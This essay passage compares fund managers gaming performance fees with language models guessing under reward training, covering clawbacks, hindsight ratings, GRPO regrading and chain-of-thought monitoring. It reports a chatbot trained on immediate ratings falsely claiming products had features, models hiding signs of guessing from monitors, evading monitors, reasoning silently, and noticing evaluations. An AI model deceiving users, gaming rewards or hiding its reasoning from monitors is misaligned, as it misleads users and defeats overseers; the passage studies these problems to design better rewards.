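1. The manager puts the investors' 100 into the safe investment.
2. The manager sells 110 options. Each pays its buyer 1 if a rare event happens, such as a sharp fall in share prices on a particular day. If the event has a 1 in 11 chance, a fair price for each option is 1/11, so the sale brings in 10.
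3. The fund now holds 110, exactly enough to pay the buyers if the event happens.
4. If it does not happen, the fund has gained 10%. If it does, the buyers take everything.

The fund is worth 110 with a chance of 10/11 and nothing otherwise, which averages 100, so the manager has added no value. The same method produces any return factor x, such as 1.10, with a chance of at least 1/x. The chance can be higher than 1/x because such options tend to sell for a little more than the true chance of a payout. A manager who repeats the trick every year can beat the benchmark by 10% for five years running with a chance of

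(1/1.10)⁵ ≈ 0.62,

and for ten years with a chance of about 0.39.

Andrew Lo described a similar scheme in 2001, and Agarwal and Naik found in 2004 that the returns of many share-based hedge funds resemble those from selling this kind of insurance. Foster and Young caution that this resemblance does not prove that managers do it deliberately. They add that investors lose just as much if the manager sincerely believes in the strategy. Similarly, a language model's guess can harm its user even if the model has no intention to deceive.

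A long record of success is weak evidence of skill in this setting. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, imagine an investor who thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or merely lucky. If the manager then beat the market by 8% every year, it would take about 38 years for the investor to be 95% sure the manager was talented.

Developers can often gather evidence about a model much faster. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a serious error, a developer can be about 95% confident that it makes serious errors on fewer than 1% of such questions. But this only works if someone can recognise the errors at the time. If errors only become visible after years of use, the developer is in much the same position as the investor.

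### Why delay does not remove the incentive

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can do as well as a skilled one under any contract that never makes the manager pay, as measured by the average fee divided by the average return to investors. Suppose a contract pays a fee f when the fund grows by a factor x. The skilled manager delivers x and receives f, which is f/x per unit of return. The unskilled manager delivers an average of 1 and receives f with a probability of at least 1/x, which averages at least f/x per unit of return.

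The skilled manager still earns more in dollars, because the fund grows faster. In one of their examples, both managers start with $100 million and appear to beat a safe 5% return by a further 10% a year for ten years. The skilled manager earns over $80 million in fees, while the unskilled one averages over $40 million despite adding no value.

Delaying the bonus barely changes this. Noe and Young describe a trader called McCoy, who beats the market by 5% a year by taking a 5% risk of ruin each year. His bonus is 20% of the excess return. If the bank pays him every year, he gets 1% of the fund's value each year until the crash. If it makes him wait five years, he has a 77% chance of avoiding a crash, in which case his excess return compounds to 28% and his bonus is 5.6%. Under both arrangements, he gets about 4.3% on average over the five years.

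A clawback that recovers every past bonus after a crash has the same effect as the five-year delay. McCoy keeps everything if the fund does not crash before the clawback period ends, and loses only the bonuses if it does. In Foster and Young's ten-year example, the fund has about a 39% chance of surviving, and the deferred bonus is $43 million if it does. They give $43 million as the average payment, but the average is about $17 million. The manager also collects yearly fees, and the scheme costs almost nothing to run.

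Other common remedies fail for related reasons. Under a high-water mark, a manager earns a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but the unskilled manager's fund rises every year until it collapses, so he keeps earning bonuses until then. Even for honest funds, this protection often lapses because investors withdraw their money and managers close the fund after bad results. Requiring managers to invest in the fund does not deter a risk-neutral manager, since a fair gamble leaves the average value of their stake unchanged. Some investment banks have proposed paying bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble. Noe and Young point out that such bonds pay more interest when the bank takes more risk, so managers are compensated for the risk they create.

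Foster and Young also consider a real penalty, taken from money the manager deposits in advance. Suppose the deposit is 10 and the contract lasts five years. A skilled manager could have turned that 10 into about 16.1 by investing it privately, so they will accept the contract only for a fee above 6.1. An unskilled manager has a 0.38 chance of losing the deposit and a 0.62 chance of collecting the fee, so their break-even fee is also 6.1. Any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers therefore keeps out skilled ones too.

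This last result does not apply to training a model. It depends on the skilled manager having a better use for the deposit, whereas reward points have no other use, so a developer can impose a penalty without driving away models that know the answer. The result about contracts without penalties is more relevant, because a binary reward is such a contract.

Foster and Young's *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of their argument, concludes that delayed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. An investor who could see the options would know that the 10% was payment for taking a risk. Noe and Young think that only disclosure or severe personal penalties would work.

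### How much a clawback must take back

Suppose a first check gives 1 point to every right answer, but also passes a wrong answer with chance a. A later audit catches each error that passed with chance d, and the developer then takes back m times the reward. An error that passed is worth 1 − dm on average, so the average reward for answering is

p + (1 − p)a(1 − dm).

If the developer takes back only the reward it gave, m is 1 and the last bracket is 1 − d, which cannot be negative. The average reward for answering is then at least p, so even a perfect audit cannot make abstaining better if abstaining earns 0. American-style clawbacks have this limit because they recover only the excess payment.

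The multiple needed to make a guess worth exactly zero is

m = [1 + p/((1 − p)a)] / d.

With p = 0.3 and a = d = 0.5, this is about 3.7. The table shows the effect of larger clawbacks, with a and d still at 0.5.

| Multiple taken back, m | Average reward of a guess at p = 0.3 | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | below 0 |
| 1 | 0.475 | below 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3.7 | about 0 | 0.3 |
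| 6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 14 | −1.8 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, even an answer that is certainly wrong earns more on average than abstaining, because both checks might miss the error. Taking back double the reward only gives the same incentives as a binary reward with a perfect grader. To match a user with H = 3, the developer must take back 14 times the reward. At that level, wrongly rejecting 5% of right answers would cut the average reward for right answers from 1 to 0.3.

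A better first check makes the required multiple larger. If the check passes only one error in ten, the same user needs a multiple of 62. The clawback applies only to errors that earned a reward, so errors caught at the first check still carry no penalty. It therefore makes sense to add an immediate penalty for those errors. With a penalty of 3, the multiple for the user in the table falls from 14 to 8.

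The developer can also reward abstaining, so that it doesn't need to take back more than it gave. With a and d at 0.5 and m at 1, a model that is 75% sure gets an average reward of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8125 by answering. If "I don't know" also earns 0.8125, answering earns more than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure. A fund cannot easily copy this, because it would have to pay unskilled managers nearly as much for staying out of the market as it pays skilled ones for succeeding in it.

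### Rating advice after seeing the result

A developer can also wait to give a reward until the consequences of an answer are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. The usual practice is to train on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. These ratings depend partly on what people expect to happen next, and the model can raise those expectations by exaggerating.

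In the main experiment, a chatbot that gives shopping advice is given facts about three products, each with a price and eight features. The customer has to ask for these facts, and sometimes a feature is not specified. A larger language model plays the customer, decides whether to buy, and compares the chatbot's service with an alternative. In the standard version, it makes this comparison at the end of the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learns whether the product met the customer's needs.

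Liang and colleagues measured the true benefit to the customer on a scale much like the payoffs for answering a question. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

Training Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, on immediate ratings raised customer satisfaction but pushed the true benefit below zero, meaning that customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. Training it on hindsight ratings raised both measures and made the true benefit positive. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer had that resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

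The hindsight model also did better on tests of truthfulness and hallucination, although its training had covered only shopping. The standard version did worse on these tests than the model it started from. Liang and colleagues found similar benefits for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and in a study with human participants.

The simulation does not have to be accurate in every detail. Liang and colleagues point out that its errors are independent of what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. But the simulation does need to expose the false claim. Ratings matched the true benefit best when the simulated customer learned all the relevant facts, and less well when they learned only some. In the clawback formula, d was high because a customer who buys a television soon finds out its resolution, and the developer already knew the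 facts about every product. A simulation cannot reveal that a model invented a court case if neither the simulator nor the customer would notice.

### Late rewards and early choices

A developer who finds a grading error cannot literally take the reward back from the model, because training has already changed the model's parameters. To correct the error, the developer has to grade the old responses again and train on the new rewards, which is possible only if the responses were kept.

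GRPO complicates clawbacks because each response's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, one error that the grader passed, four errors that it caught and two abstentions. Under a binary reward, the group's mean is 0.25. If an audit later finds the passed error, the mean falls to 0.125.

| Response | Advantage before the audit | Advantage after the audit |
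|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.75 | +0.875 |
| Error that passed | +0.75 | −0.125 |
| Each error caught at once | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Each abstention | −0.25 | −0.125 |

A full correction therefore changes the advantage of all eight responses. Even after the correction, errors and abstentions get the same advantage, so regrading the group removes the reward for errors the grader first missed but not the incentive to guess.

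Delay also makes clawbacks harder. By the time someone finds an error, thousands of further updates may have changed the model so much that it rarely produces the old response. Policy-gradient methods work best with responses from the current model, so an old response is a less reliable guide to what needs changing. If the developer has already replaced the model, the correction can only help its successor.

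It is also hard to tell from a late reward which choice caused the error. Suppose a model writes a report with 20 factual claims, and a client later finds that one is false. GRPO gives every part of a response the same advantage, so a penalty for the report also discourages the 19 sound claims. Over many reports, sound claims will appear in successful responses more often than false ones, so training can gradually separate them. If an auditor identified the false claim, the developer could penalise that claim alone, but this would take the auditor more work.

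The problem is worse for precautions that rarely make a difference. Noe and Young discuss a bank's risk manager, whose neglect usually has no visible consequences. Suppose neglect creates a 1% risk of disaster in a given year, and careful work costing the manager £10,000 removes it. A bonus for avoiding disaster must be £1 million to justify the effort, and the bank would also pay it to a careless manager 99 times in 100. Similarly, if looking up a source raises a model's chance of being right from 98% to 99%, the lookup raises the expected outcome reward by only 0.01 of a point, which a small deduction for longer responses could cancel.

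A developer can avoid this by rewarding the lookup itself, or by having a grader score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The model then gets a clear signal when it makes the choice. But it may learn to produce steps that look careful without using them to reach its answer. Noe and Young describe the same problem with financial analysts, because an outsider can hardly tell a diligent search for risks from one that only looks diligent.

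### Reading the reasoning

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is its nearest equivalent to disclosing a strategy. This reasoning can show that the model is guessing even when the final answer does not. In the experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, the model trained without a penalty wrote that it was stuck and then answered anyway. A monitor, usually another language model, could catch such remarks before the answer reached the user.

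*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of oversight but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. The paper mainly covers signs that a model intends to misbehave, but a monitor can look for signs of guessing in the same way. A developer who punishes the model whenever the monitor flags a guess may teach it to leave out the remarks that reveal guessing and keep guessing. The final answer would then look better supported than it was.

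Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward designed to avoid this. It rewards the model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its output, and does not use a monitor's verdict. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. All three became easier to monitor.

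A reader can often predict a model's answer from its reasoning without learning whether the model had good grounds for it. If a model writes "the date was 30 September" and then answers "30 September", the answer is perfectly predictable, but the reader still doesn't know whether the model guessed. To expose guessing, the reasoning would also have to reflect how uncertain the model was.

Reading the reasoning is also becoming less useful as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening in these tests, some faster than AISI had expected.

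The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives figures from AISI's tests on maths problems. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only those that would take about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

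The trend may continue, because the progress that makes models more capable also contributes to it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

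A missing or tidy explanation is now weaker evidence about whether a model guessed, though none of this shows that models are hiding guesses. When a model could solve a hard problem only by writing out the steps, an answer without them was probably a guess. Now the model may have worked the answer out silently. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that needs long reasoning, but it may help less with an invented birthday, which takes little reasoning.

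A model that recognises a test might answer more carefully than usual. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs of one test before release. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by sampling answers that real users have already received.

Developers can also ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. Investors cannot rerun a fund manager's year to see whether the strategy would succeed again.
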